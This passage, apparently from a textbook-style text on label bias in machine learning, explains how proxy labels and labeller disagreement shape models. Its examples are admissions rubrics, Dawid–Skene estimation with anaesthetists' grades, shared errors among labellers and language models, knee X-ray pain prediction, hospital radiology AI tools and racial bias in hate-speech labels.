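That change in probability averaged 0.91, so b = 2.5 adds about 4.6 points. Admitting the top 20% by predicted score would then let in almost no women.

For the alternative, the researchers worked with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 items, with 335 from transcripts, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from CVs. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on every item. The researchers then trained the final model on those scores and some structured data, without demographic fields. The table compares this model with the other methods they tried.

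| Model | What it does about gender | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | Leaves out the demographic fields | Admits fewer and fewer women as b rises |
| Redacted embeddings | Neutralises names, pronouns and similar cues first | Can still reproduce the bias, since the embeddings predict gender with an AUC of 81.3% |
| Marginalised | Averages the predictions for the male and female versions | Admits fewer women and a weaker class than the rubric |
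| Orthogonalised | Makes each feature uncorrelated with gender | Moves towards equal admission rates and admits a weaker class than the rubric |
| "Kitchen sink" | Adds the rubric to ordinary embeddings | Predicts the biased scores better than the rubric alone, but the original scores worse |
| Rubric | Uses no embeddings | Has a male–female gap near zero and admits the strongest and most gender-balanced class |

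The "kitchen sink" result matches the earlier finding that dropping features can help when the label is a proxy. The reason marginalisation failed is less obvious. Even when trained on the original scores, the embedding model scored the female version of an application 0.64 points higher than the male version. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings missed some qualifications that were more common among women, so gender stood in for them, and averaging the two versions removed that advantage. They suggest that a missing qualification could also explain why Amazon's abandoned hiring tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", which most people blame on biased hiring records.

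The rubric succeeded partly because of how the test was designed. The added bias depended only on gender, and the rubric scores contain little information about gender (their AUC for predicting it was 61.7%), so the model could learn little of the bias. The rubric was also very likely to predict the "true" scores well, because it came from the guide that officers used to produce them, and the researchers revised it when early predictions differed sharply from the officers' judgement.

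Two further tests are more informative. One used students' first-year grades in core quantitative courses as the ground truth, and students selected using the rubric again did better than those selected using the embeddings. But only people who were admitted and enrolled have such grades, so selective labels limit this test too.

In the other test, the researchers added a bias towards applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric model still showed almost no gap between male and female versions of an application, and it admitted more women than the embedding model. But the quality of its class fell as the bias grew, and eventually dropped below that of the embedding model's class. The applicant's degree subject is an item in the rubric, so the model could learn to overvalue it. (The researchers had also exempted those subjects from the usual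 penalty on large coefficients, which made the bias easier to learn.)

Using a rubric therefore doesn't require assuming anything about how men and women compare, but somebody has to decide which items belong in it and whether past selectors weighed them properly. Franglen's program was itself a kind of rubric. Its criteria came from the way his colleagues judged applicants, and they included surname and place of birth because those affected his colleagues' judgement. Asking officers which criteria are legitimate should exclude surname, but it may not exclude a preference for certain schools or careers that the officers sincerely believe in. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what admissions should reward.

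## Anaesthetists rating patients: estimating the truth from several labellers

A developer who has only a panel's joint verdict on each applicant cannot compare one assessor with another. When several people label the same items separately, their disagreements give some evidence of who makes which mistakes. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, the statisticians Dawid and Skene (1979) worked out how to use these disagreements to estimate both the labellers' error rates and the true answers, even when nobody knows any of the answers for certain. Researchers still use their algorithm to combine labels.

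Their data covered 45 patients. Five anaesthetists separately read a standard form about each patient and graded the patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic from 1 to 4. The first anaesthetist did this three times, some weeks apart, so each patient has seven grades. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) reprint all 315 grades in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*. The seven grades agree for only 16 patients, and the first anaesthetist gave 13 patients more than one grade from the same form.

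### The algorithm

If we knew every patient's true grade, we could count how often each anaesthetist got it wrong. If we knew how often each anaesthetist got it wrong, we could work out every patient's probable grade. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so their algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations. It has two sets of unknowns, here roughly in the notation of Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*:

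- π(k) is the share of patients whose true grade is k.
- θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that anaesthetist j gives grade l to a patient whose true grade is k. Each anaesthetist has a table of these, with a row for each true grade, and every row adds up to 1.

The calculation then runs as follows.

1. Guess each patient's true grade. The usual first guess is the majority vote, according to *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021).
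2. In the M-step (for "maximisation"), treat the current guesses as correct and re-estimate the unknowns. π(k) is the average, over all patients, of the probability that the patient's grade is k. θⱼ(k, l) is the sum of those probabilities over the patients to whom j gave grade l, divided by their sum over all the patients j graded.
3. In the E-step (for "expectation"), use the new tables to work out each patient's probable grade. If yⱼ is the grade that anaesthetist j gave, then

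   P(true grade is k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

   and dividing by the total over all four grades makes the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Each labeller gets a full table because people make different kinds of mistake. Pullin and colleagues also fitted the model to the judgements of five dentists who looked for decay in dental X-rays. Four were very accurate on healthy teeth but less so on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better at spotting decay. The E-step gives the fifth dentist's "decayed" less weight than the others', whereas a majority vote weights them all equally.

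The multiplication in the E-step relies on the main assumption, that labellers err independently of one another once the true grade is fixed.

### One round with twelve patients

Suppose three labellers, A, B and C, call each of 12 patients fit or unfit.

| Number of patients | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | fit | fit | fit | fit |
| 2 | fit | fit | unfit | fit |
| 2 | fit | unfit | fit | fit |
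| 3 | unfit | unfit | unfit | unfit |
| 1 | fit | unfit | unfit | unfit |

By majority vote, eight patients are fit and four are unfit. The first M-step uses these labels as the truth. By that standard, A never calls a fit patient unfit but calls one of the four unfit patients fit. B and C each call two of the eight fit patients unfit and make no mistakes about the unfit ones.

The E-step then gives the last patient, whom only A called fit, these scores:

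fit: 8/12 × 1 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/24

unfit: 4/12 × 1/4 × 1 × 1 = 1/12

The second is twice the first, so the patient has a one-in-three chance of being fit. The other 11 patients keep their majority label, because the calculation for each one's alternative label includes a probability of zero.

In the next M-step, the last patient counts as a third of a fit patient and two-thirds of an unfit one. B's and C's rate of calling fit people unfit rises from 25% to 28%, and A's rate of calling unfit people fit falls from 25% to 18%. That raises the patient's chance of being fit to just under 50%. It reaches 59% after three rounds and 82% after ten, and continues towards 100%. (Dawid and Skene describe the method as "slow but sure".)

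The algorithm therefore overrules the majority. B and C have each raised false alarms about other patients, so they could plausibly both have done so here, while A has no other recorded mistakes. Weighing the votes this way is sensible, but 12 patients seem too few to justify near-certainty.

### Too sure of the answer

The same thing happened with the real grades. Swartz and colleagues call Dawid and Skene's probabilities unrealistically accurate, because most of them are 0 or 1. The model estimates 63 unknowns from 315 grades. Swartz and colleagues refitted it six times with Bayesian methods, which also use prior beliefs about how often doctors misjudge a patient. The answers for two patients changed a good deal.

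| Patient | Grades received | Dawid and Skene's estimate | Six Bayesian refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Four 2s and three 1s | Grade 2, with certainty | 43% to 89% for grade 2, the rest for grade 1 |
| 36 | Four 3s and three 4s | Grade 4, with certainty | 60% to 98% for grade 3, the rest for grade 4 |

Dawid and Skene warned that the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. This may explain the result for patient 36. For patient 3, the most probable grade depends on the choice of prior. But in Pullin and colleagues' Bayesian refit, the grades of only five of the 45 patients remained in real doubt, and most of the anaesthetists' errors were one grade out.

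Patient 12 was one of those five. The first anaesthetist gave the patient a 2 on all three readings, but three of the others gave a 3 and one gave a 4. The refit assigned grade 2. The formula multiplies in the first anaesthetist's probability three times, as if three different people had given a 2, although someone who misjudges a form once may well misjudge it the same way again. Counting the three readings as one would probably change the estimate to grade 3.

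*BayesPath* (2026), which adapts Dawid and Skene's model to an AI system that reads microscope slides, makes such a correction. The system reads several views of each slide, and the formula scales down its answers so that together they count as one vote. The algorithm identified the system's main misreadings, such as taking heart tissue for muscle, without any correct answers to learn from.

One ambiguity also remains however much data we collect. If we call every fit patient unfit and every unfit patient fit in the 12-patient example, and adjust the labellers' tables to match, the new version fits the recorded answers exactly as well as the old one, even though all three labellers are wrong most of the time in it. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that someone has to specify which version is right, for instance by naming a labeller who is better than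 chance. Swartz and colleagues assume that each doctor is more likely to give the correct grade than any particular wrong one. This assumption is reasonable for anaesthetists, but it can fail for part of a dataset.

### When more labellers make the result worse

If each of three labellers errs independently on 30% of items, the majority is wrong when all three err or exactly two do:

0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216.

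So three people voting are wrong 21.6% of the time, and five are wrong 16.3% of the time. Now suppose a prejudice that all the labellers share makes each of them err on 60% of the items about one group. The same formula gives

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

| Labellers | Majority wrong if each errs 30% of the time | Majority wrong if each errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 64.8% |
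| 5 | 16.3% | 68.3% |
| 25 | about 2% | about 85% |

Voting brings the result closer to the answer most labellers tend to give. For this group that answer is wrong, so a developer who pays for more labellers gets worse labels.

The developer can't discover this by measuring agreement. Suppose everyone in the group is fit, and each labeller wrongly says "unfit" 60% of the time. Three labellers will be unanimous on 28% of the group (0.6³ + 0.4³). They would also be unanimous on 28% if everyone were unfit and each labeller correctly said so 60% of the time. Each combination of votes is as common in one case as in the other, so the developer can't tell the two apart from the labels. Giving each labeller a separate error table for the group doesn't help either, because the algorithm would still have to assume that labellers are usually right, which is false here.

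Dawid and Skene's algorithm tends to hide shared errors and report low error rates. It belongs to a family called latent class models, which sort items into unobserved classes that account for the pattern of labels. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, explains why the error rates come out too low. Let α be the model's estimate of a test's false positive rate and β its estimate of the rate of missed cases. If the model wrongly puts a share s of the healthy people into its "ill" class, and the test results depend only on the model's class, then

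true false positive rate = (1 − s)α + s(1 − β).

Any useful test gives positive results more often in the "ill" class than in the "healthy" one, so 1 − β is larger than α, and mixing in some of 1 − β can only raise the total. The same reasoning applies to missed cases.

Spencer compares such estimates with the truth in two sets of data. In the first, 666 people took three hearing tests. The model estimated a false positive rate of 12.9% for the first test, but the rate was 40.1% by a more trustworthy standard. The formula implies that the model classed about 38% of the people with normal hearing as "impaired". In the second, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three questions about failing or near-failing grades and compared the answers with the registrar's records. One question was whether they had ever received a D or an F. The model estimated that 2.1% of the graduates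 with such a grade denied it, but the records showed that 26.2% did. Presumably, people who concealed a bad grade in one answer also concealed it in the others, and the model treated their consistent answers as true.

Two AI models checking the same claims can mislead a developer in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that both accept as

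p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models accept 0.5% of the false claims if ρ is zero, and as many as 5% if ρ is about 0.69. Nobody can calculate ρ without knowing which claims are false.

They did find a way to prove that some shared errors exist. They asked each model about pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If two models both accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. Across 15 language models, up to 37% of the claims that two models' answers agreed on were false, and such contradictions could certify at least 11% without any labels. The rest were errors that a model made consistently, accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one. Prejudice is usually consistent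 in this way. A manager who rates the day worker above an equally good night worker will also deny that the night worker is better, so he never contradicts himself.

Choosing dissimilar labellers helped only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activations, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the activations.

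*JABER* (2026) adds the shared bias to the model. The designer lists features of a task that might push all the labellers towards the same answer, and when the bias may be active, repeated agreement no longer counts as independent evidence. This is an improvement if the designer suspects the right features. The more traditional solution is double sampling, which means checking a subset of the items with an error-free method. As Swartz and colleagues point out, there may be no such method, or it may be too expensive.

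### Difficult items, and items with one label

Several later methods relax other parts of the 1979 model. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, allows some items to be harder than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula for the probability that labeller m is right about item i:

1 / (1 + exp(−αₘβᵢ)),

where α is the labeller's ability and β is how easy the item is. A labeller with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 60% of the time when β is 0.2. As β approaches zero, even a very able labeller is reduced to guessing. With both numbers positive the probability never falls below one half, so a difficult item in this sense is one that confuses people. It doesn't describe an item that leads most of them to the same wrong answer.

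A 2010 method by Raykar and colleagues, which Chew and colleagues list among the further refinements, trains a classifier while estimating the labellers' accuracy. In the E-step, the classifier's prediction from the item's own features replaces the overall class frequency π. A scan that looks like those already judged cancerous therefore starts with a higher probability of cancer, before the votes are counted. This is useful when each item has few labels. But if the labellers all mark down applicants from certain schools, the classifier will learn to do so too, and its predictions will then reinforce their votes.

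Most large datasets record only one label per item, which leaves no disagreements to analyse. Confident learning, a method published by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang in 2021, compares each label with a model's prediction instead. The developer splits the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so no model is tested on items it was trained on. For each class, the developer then takes the items with that label and uses their average predicted probability of belonging to the class as a threshold. Suppose photos labelled "wolf" have an average wolf probability of 0.7. If a photo labelled "dog" has a wolf probability of 0.85, it exceeds the threshold, and the method counts it as a likely wolf that was mislabelled. Counting such cases for every pair of classes gives an estimate of how often labellers mistake one class for another.

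Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used this method in 2021 to audit the test sets of ten well-known datasets. People then checked the labels it flagged and confirmed about half as errors. The researchers estimated that at least 6% of the labels were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs long used to compare image-recognition models. If mislabelled images made up somewhat more of the test, a smaller model could overtake a larger one once the labels were corrected.

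The method is good at finding occasional slips, because a mislabelled wolf stands out from thousands of correctly labelled ones. It can't find a mistake that labellers make every time, such as the managers' low marks for night workers, because the model's predictions match the labels.

### One truth, or one for each labeller

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each item has a single true class. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes each labeller in the model as a noisy channel from that truth. A patient's fitness arguably has a single true class, but it's less clear that a remark's offensiveness does, since two people can reasonably disagree about it. Chew and colleagues therefore extended their model to cover both possibilities, and proposed a test of which one fits a given task.

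Because labels are categories, they apply their split into item, labeller and momentary error to the log-odds of a correct answer and not to the label itself. In the extended version, labeller i has a personal truth about item j,

μ(i, j) = μ(j) + δ(i, j),

where δ is a stable difference in how that person reads the item. Someone can still make mistakes by this standard, such as missing the sarcasm in a remark that they would consider offensive if they noticed it.

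They tested the framework on VariErr, a dataset of 500 language-inference items. Each item consists of two statements, and the labeller decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, one reader will say that "a man is playing a guitar on stage" implies that a musician is performing, and another will object that the man might be an actor. Four people labelled every item and wrote an explanation for each label. Two months later the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it.

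The first analysis assumed that one label for each item was true for all labellers, the label that received the most favourable judgements. The odds of departing from it varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds), less between labellers (0.30) and least between "trials" (0.22). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, or an error rate of roughly 35% against 6%. Sentence length and shared vocabulary made no clear difference. But the ambiguity result is almost true by definition, because Chew and colleagues counted an item as ambiguous if the labellers had accepted more than one answer to it.

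The "trials" are also a poor measure of momentary error, because they are two ways of scoring the same label and nobody labelled an item twice. The first scores a label by whether it matches the consensus, and the second also considers whether the labeller still accepted the explanation. Under the second, a label that differs from the consensus counts as no error if the labeller has since rejected the explanation. The figure of 0.22 is therefore weak evidence about tiredness or distraction.

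In the second analysis, a label counted as an error if the labeller who gave it later rejected the explanation. Nearly all the variation was now between labellers (a standard deviation of 1.19) rather than between items (0.05). The odds of an error were about a third lower for ambiguous items, so people tended to stand by their answers even where others gave different ones. This fits the idea of personal truths, but it would also happen if some people were more forgiving of their own work.

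The test used all 7,710 judgements that the four people made of their own and one another's labels. It divided the variation in whether a judge accepts a label into four sources. If there is one shared truth, the differences between items should be far larger than those from the other sources. If each person has their own truth, the larger differences should be between labellers and between particular pairs of labeller and judge, because some people consistently find each other's reasoning convincing.

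| Source of variation | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| How strict the judge is | 1.16 | 49% |
| The item | 0.94 | 40% |
| The pairing of labeller and judge | 0.23 | 10% |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 | 1% |

Judges accepted about 90% of labels in a typical case. Under the fitted model, a judge one standard deviation stricter than average would accept about 77%, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept about 97%.

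Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better, but the numbers seem more mixed. The two sources of variation expected to dominate under individual truths add up to 0.25, well below the 0.94 for items. The conclusion depends mainly on the variation between judges, but a strict judge and a lenient one may agree about which reading of a sentence is best and differ only in how bad an explanation must be before they reject it. With only four judges, one unusually strict person could also account for much of the 1.16.

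The answer affects how a developer should handle disagreements. If the labellers share one truth, it makes sense to rewrite confusing items, improve the instructions and combine the votes. If each has their own, Chew and colleagues recommend keeping every answer and training the model on the whole distribution. They call the test evidence, not proof, because two labellers might find each other convincing for reasons unrelated to their point of view. For example, both might use the shortcut of assuming that a statement follows if it repeats many of the same words. Their shared mistake would then look the same as a shared perspective, and a developer who kept it as legitimate variation would train the model on an error.

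## Knee X-rays: the radiologist's grade or the patient's pain

Dawid and Skene's anaesthetists all used the same four-point scale, so combining their grades can't recover anything the scale leaves out. The same is true of radiologists who grade knee X-rays. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a network on the pain that patients reported instead of radiologists' grades. This changed who supplied the label, whereas the remedy in the health spending case replaced one administrative column with another.

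### A gap the grade doesn't explain

Knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint gradually breaks down, affects about 10% of American men over 60 and 13% of women. Radiologists usually rate its severity on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and summarises visible damage such as bone spurs and a narrowing gap between the bones. A grade of 2 or more counts as osteoarthritis. The scale dates from 1957, and its inventors developed it in white British populations.

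Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients with the same grade. Stress, isolation or other circumstances may make the same damage hurt more, in which case psychological and social support might help. Or their knees may have damage that the grade misses, which would be a reason to offer physical therapy or surgery.

The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Pierson and colleagues used X-rays and pain reports from 4,172 patients, collected at up to five visits over four years. Patients rated how much each knee hurt during activities such as straightening it fully, and their answers gave a score from 0 to 100. The researchers trained the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on the other 1,295, of whom 16% were Black.

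In the test group, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average than other patients' (97% of whom were White). To find out how much of this gap a measure of severity explains, the researchers fitted

pain = a + b × severity + c × Black,

where "Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The number c is the gap that remains between patients with equal severity. They did the same for income and education.

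| Patients compared | Gap in pain | Gap at the same grade | Gap at the same network score | Explained by grade | Explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

### What the grade left out

The network did not ignore the radiologists entirely. During training it minimised

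(pain − predicted pain)² + λ Σⱼ (feature j − predicted feature j)²,

where the 19 features were radiologists' assessments of each image, including the grade itself. These steered the network towards medically meaningful parts of the picture, and λ set how much they counted. Pain remained the main target.

The network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the radiologist's grade. Even so, the score is a poor guide to how much pain any one person has, though it can still account for part of a difference in average pain between groups.

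The score's finer gradations don't fully explain the improvement. When the researchers sorted the scores into five bins of the same sizes as the five grades, the bins matched the grades only 49% of the time but still predicted pain better. Controlling for all 19 of the radiologists' features didn't weaken the link between the score and pain. So the X-rays contained information about pain that the radiologists' labels left out.

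A network trained to predict the grade would also have learned to ignore what the grade leaves out. The researchers trained one to check their methods, and it explained 87% of the variation in the grades. It was a success by the usual test of agreement with experts, but the grades themselves explained only 9% of the racial gap in pain.

The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. The researchers retrained the pain network without any Black patients, then compared it with networks trained on five equally large sets that did include them. The network trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while the others averaged 4.9 times as much. Changing the label thus raised the explained share from 9% to roughly 21%, and including Black patients raised it to about 45%.

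### Who would qualify for surgery

Formal guidelines for knee replacement require only some evidence of damage on an X-ray, but in practice patients with higher grades are more likely to have the operation. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule under which a knee qualifies if it is severely painful and has a grade of at least 3. Under this rule, 11% of Black patients' knees were eligible. Replacing the grade with the network's score, while counting the same number of knees as severely damaged, raised the eligible share to 22%. The share of Black patients' knees that were severely painful but ineligible fell from 51% to 40%.

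Some of this increase was to be expected, because the rule already requires severe pain and a score trained to predict pain will overlap with that requirement more than the grade does. But eligibility rose much less for lower-income patients, from 10% to 13%, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The simulation also can't show whether the newly eligible patients would benefit from an operation.

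### Is the pain in the knee?

Predicting pain from a knee image does not prove that the pain is in the knee rather than "in the head", although a slide presentation from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, draws that conclusion from the study. The network learns the average pain reported by people whose X-rays look alike. Pain caused by stress will average out only if it is equally common whatever the X-ray looks like, which is not the case if the image also reveals who the patient is.

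*Reading Race* (2021) found that standard networks, unlike clinical experts, could predict patients' self-reported race from several types of medical image, even after the researchers had cropped or degraded the images.

Suppose that knee damage causes the same amount of pain, K, on average in both groups, and that stress adds 10.6 points for every Black patient. A network that could recognise race would predict K + 10.6 for Black patients and K for everyone else. If we entered its prediction as "severity" in the equation above, c would fall to zero, and the network would seem to explain the entire gap even though stress, not the knee, caused all of it.

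Pierson and colleagues tested for this. Their score still predicted pain after they controlled for race, income and education, and it beat the grade within every group. These results show that the network did more than recognise race. But the imaginary network could also pass both tests, because its predictions still track K within each group.

The network trained without Black patients is better evidence. It could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it still explained about a fifth of the gap. That part probably reflects features of the knee that cause pain in patients of any race. The further rise to 45% is harder to interpret. Black patients may, as the researchers believe, more often have kinds of damage that the network could learn only from their X-rays, but a network that had started to recognise race would produce the same rise.

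A network can also use the hospital or scanner as a shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), a framework for detecting such shortcuts, cites a case in which the scanner's identity predicted hip fracture labels perfectly. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and outcomes in the Osteoarthritis Initiative differed considerably between clinical centres, so a network that recognised the centre could use it to predict outcomes. Pierson and colleagues had partly addressed this by training on four of the five centres and testing on the fifth. Their network explained an average of 31% of the racial gap across the five possible splits, compared with 7% for the grade.

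Soft-tissue damage is an obvious candidate for what the grade misses. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference of MRI-defined cartilage and meniscal damage* that a network could infer such damage from ordinary X-rays in the same dataset. But in the 22% of observations with MRI scores, Pierson and colleagues found that radiologists' ratings of cartilage, meniscus and bone marrow explained only 2% of the racial gap, against 52% for their own network. Either those ratings also miss something important, or part of what the network detects isn't damage.

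### Pain and severity are different constructs

Even a network that used only the knee would be predicting pain, which is a different construct from disease severity. Many people with badly damaged joints feel little pain, and others with nearly normal X-rays feel a lot. As a measure of structural damage, a pain report is a proxy that also reflects stress, sleep and how each person uses the scale. But it is much closer than the radiologist's grade to what should be measured when the aim is to find people who need relief.

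Patients are also better placed than anyone else to supply this label. Grote and Keeling's *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) cites research in which clinicians wrongly believed that Black people had thicker skin and less sensitive nerve endings. A doctor's estimate of a patient's pain could carry that prejudice into the data.

Grote and Keeling support using such a network to help doctors, even if it were more accurate for Black patients than for White ones, provided that the doctors' final decisions are fair. But they object that Pierson and colleagues offer no causal account of why the pain should originate in the knee. They argue that if the pain comes from stress or physically demanding work, it may return after surgery, and the extra operations will do more harm than good. (Demanding work is a less convincing example than stress, since it can damage the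 knee itself.) They also suggest that a better grading scale might be a simpler solution than a network. They think the most critical issue is arguably whether there is good evidence that such a tool works in practice, and they call for field trials, some of them possibly randomised.

Existing surgical results can't replace such a trial. *Preoperatively predicting failure to achieve the minimum clinically important difference* (2025) found no racial difference in how often patients at one medical centre benefited from knee replacement, while a meta-analysis of two decades of research found worse outcomes for Black patients. Both cover only people who had the operation under current practice, not the patients in question, who currently don't get it.

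### Grades, pain and operations since 2021

Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, found a similar mismatch in a much larger set of records, from 33,553 patients of the Emory health system. They sorted the 20,030 patients with suitable pain scores into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses. One group, which was 54% Black, had severe pain, averaging 8 out of 10, with only moderate damage. Another, which was 29% Black, had more damage but pain of only about 4 out of 10. Within three years, an estimated 18% of the first group and 28% of the second had a knee replacement.

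The grade predicted surgery far better than pain did. An increase of one standard deviation in the grade, roughly one grade, doubled the rate of surgery, while an increase of one standard deviation in pain raised it by about 5%, which wasn't statistically significant. This probably understates pain's influence, because the model also included the three groups, which the researchers had defined partly by pain. After these adjustments, White patients had surgery at 1.5 times the rate of Black patients, but the records didn't include insurance, income or patients' preferences.

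These results fit the worry that surgeons pass over people whose pain is worse than their X-ray grade would predict. But the researchers also suggest that doctors could refer the high-pain group for treatment of pain that originates in the nervous system, rather than repeat mechanical treatments of limited benefit. Pierson and colleagues, who studied similar patients, thought more of them might need surgery. Neither dataset shows which treatment would work.

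Developers can also use the operation itself as the label, as in *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* (2026), which predicts who will have one. This label is reasonable for planning a hospital's workload, but as a measure of who needs surgery, it has the same weakness as the admissions panel's verdicts at St George's. If surgeons give too much weight to the grade, the model will learn to do the same.

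### Five tools at one hospital

The knee study found information in the images that the experts' label had left out. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) studied a different gap, between the answers experts record as labels and how they reach a diagnosis in practice. They spent 11 months in the radiology department of an American hospital, which they call Urbanside, following 23 managers (mostly practising radiologists) as they evaluated five AI tools.

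All five tools had impressive published results. The bone age tool, which estimates a child's skeletal maturity from a hand X-ray, had a reported accuracy of 0.989 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The managers then tested the tools on the hospital's own cases, using labels from its own experts, and none met expectations. One manager said "The segmentation is atrocious!" about the tool that outlines brain tumours, which had included half the patient's scalp.

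The managers began to examine the labels for an explanation. Some labellers had read mammograms without the patient's earlier images, to keep the comparison with the software fair. Radiologists consider it malpractice to skip those images in ordinary practice. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish "know-what", the answer an expert writes down, from "know-how", the practices that make the answer trustworthy, such as checking a patient's history or ordering another scan. The labels recorded only the answer, and experts often disagreed on the answer for bone age and tumour outlines.

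This account explains convincingly why high agreement with expert labels didn't satisfy the managers, but less convincingly why the tools failed. The tool that included half a scalp had learned from pristine research scans, so its error looks more like trouble with unfamiliar images than a subtle fault in the labels. The breast cancer tools fit the explanation worst, because their developers had used better labels than the hospital did.

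| Tool | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Went forward |
| Brain tumour outlines | Experts' outlines, checked by a neuroradiologist | One neuroradiologist's outlines | Went forward |
| Urgent chest X-rays | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Two radiologists' consensus | Went forward |
| Mammograms | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's reading | Uncertain |
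| Breast ultrasound | Biopsy results or diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's reading | Uncertain |

The three tools that went forward had learned only from experts' opinions. For bone age and brain tumours, the managers thought the existing methods were so poor that even a flawed tool might improve on them. The chest tool would only move urgent cases up the queue, and a radiologist would still make every diagnosis, so the managers could tolerate false alarms. For breast cancer, they knew what good evidence would look like but didn't have enough of it. When the mammogram tool disagreed with the hospital's radiologist, either could be wrong, and one manager reported many cases of each. Settling those cases would have taken biopsies or at least a year of follow-up, which cost far more than a radiologist's opinion.

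## Offensive language: whose judgement becomes the label

A biopsy can settle a disagreement about a mammogram, but no later test will show whether a remark was offensive. Developers who want a program to flag abusive posts have to ask people which posts are offensive, and the program learns those people's reactions.

### Tweets in African American English

In African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans use, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company, gave the first sentence a score of 95% and the second 6%. Sap, Card and colleagues reported these scores in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) and traced the problem to the labels.

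They studied two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, that paid online workers had labelled. Software estimated from each tweet's wording how likely it was to be in AAE. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false positives, the tweets it flagged although the labellers had not. ("White-aligned" tweets use language typical of mostly white areas.)

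| Label the classifier learned | False positives, AAE tweets | False positives, White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (smaller collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (larger collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy would not have revealed the first of these gaps, because that classifier was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of White-aligned ones. To be that accurate despite so many false positives, it must have been tested on data in which the labellers had called at least 87% of the AAE tweets offensive, so it could score well by flagging nearly all of them. The share was that high partly because the dataset's creators had searched for tweets containing terms from a hate speech list. The 46.3% false positive rate is also probably an underestimate, because the test couldn't count mistakes that the classifier shared with the labellers.

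Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets from outside the two collections. The first classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for White-aligned tweets. Among people who had stated their own race, the averages were 20.0% for Black writers and 13.5% for White writers. The researchers had to assume that tweets are, on average, equally toxic in both dialects in order to read these gaps as bias. This is another version of "we're all equal", and they accept that checking it would take a deep understanding of the norms around swearing and insult.

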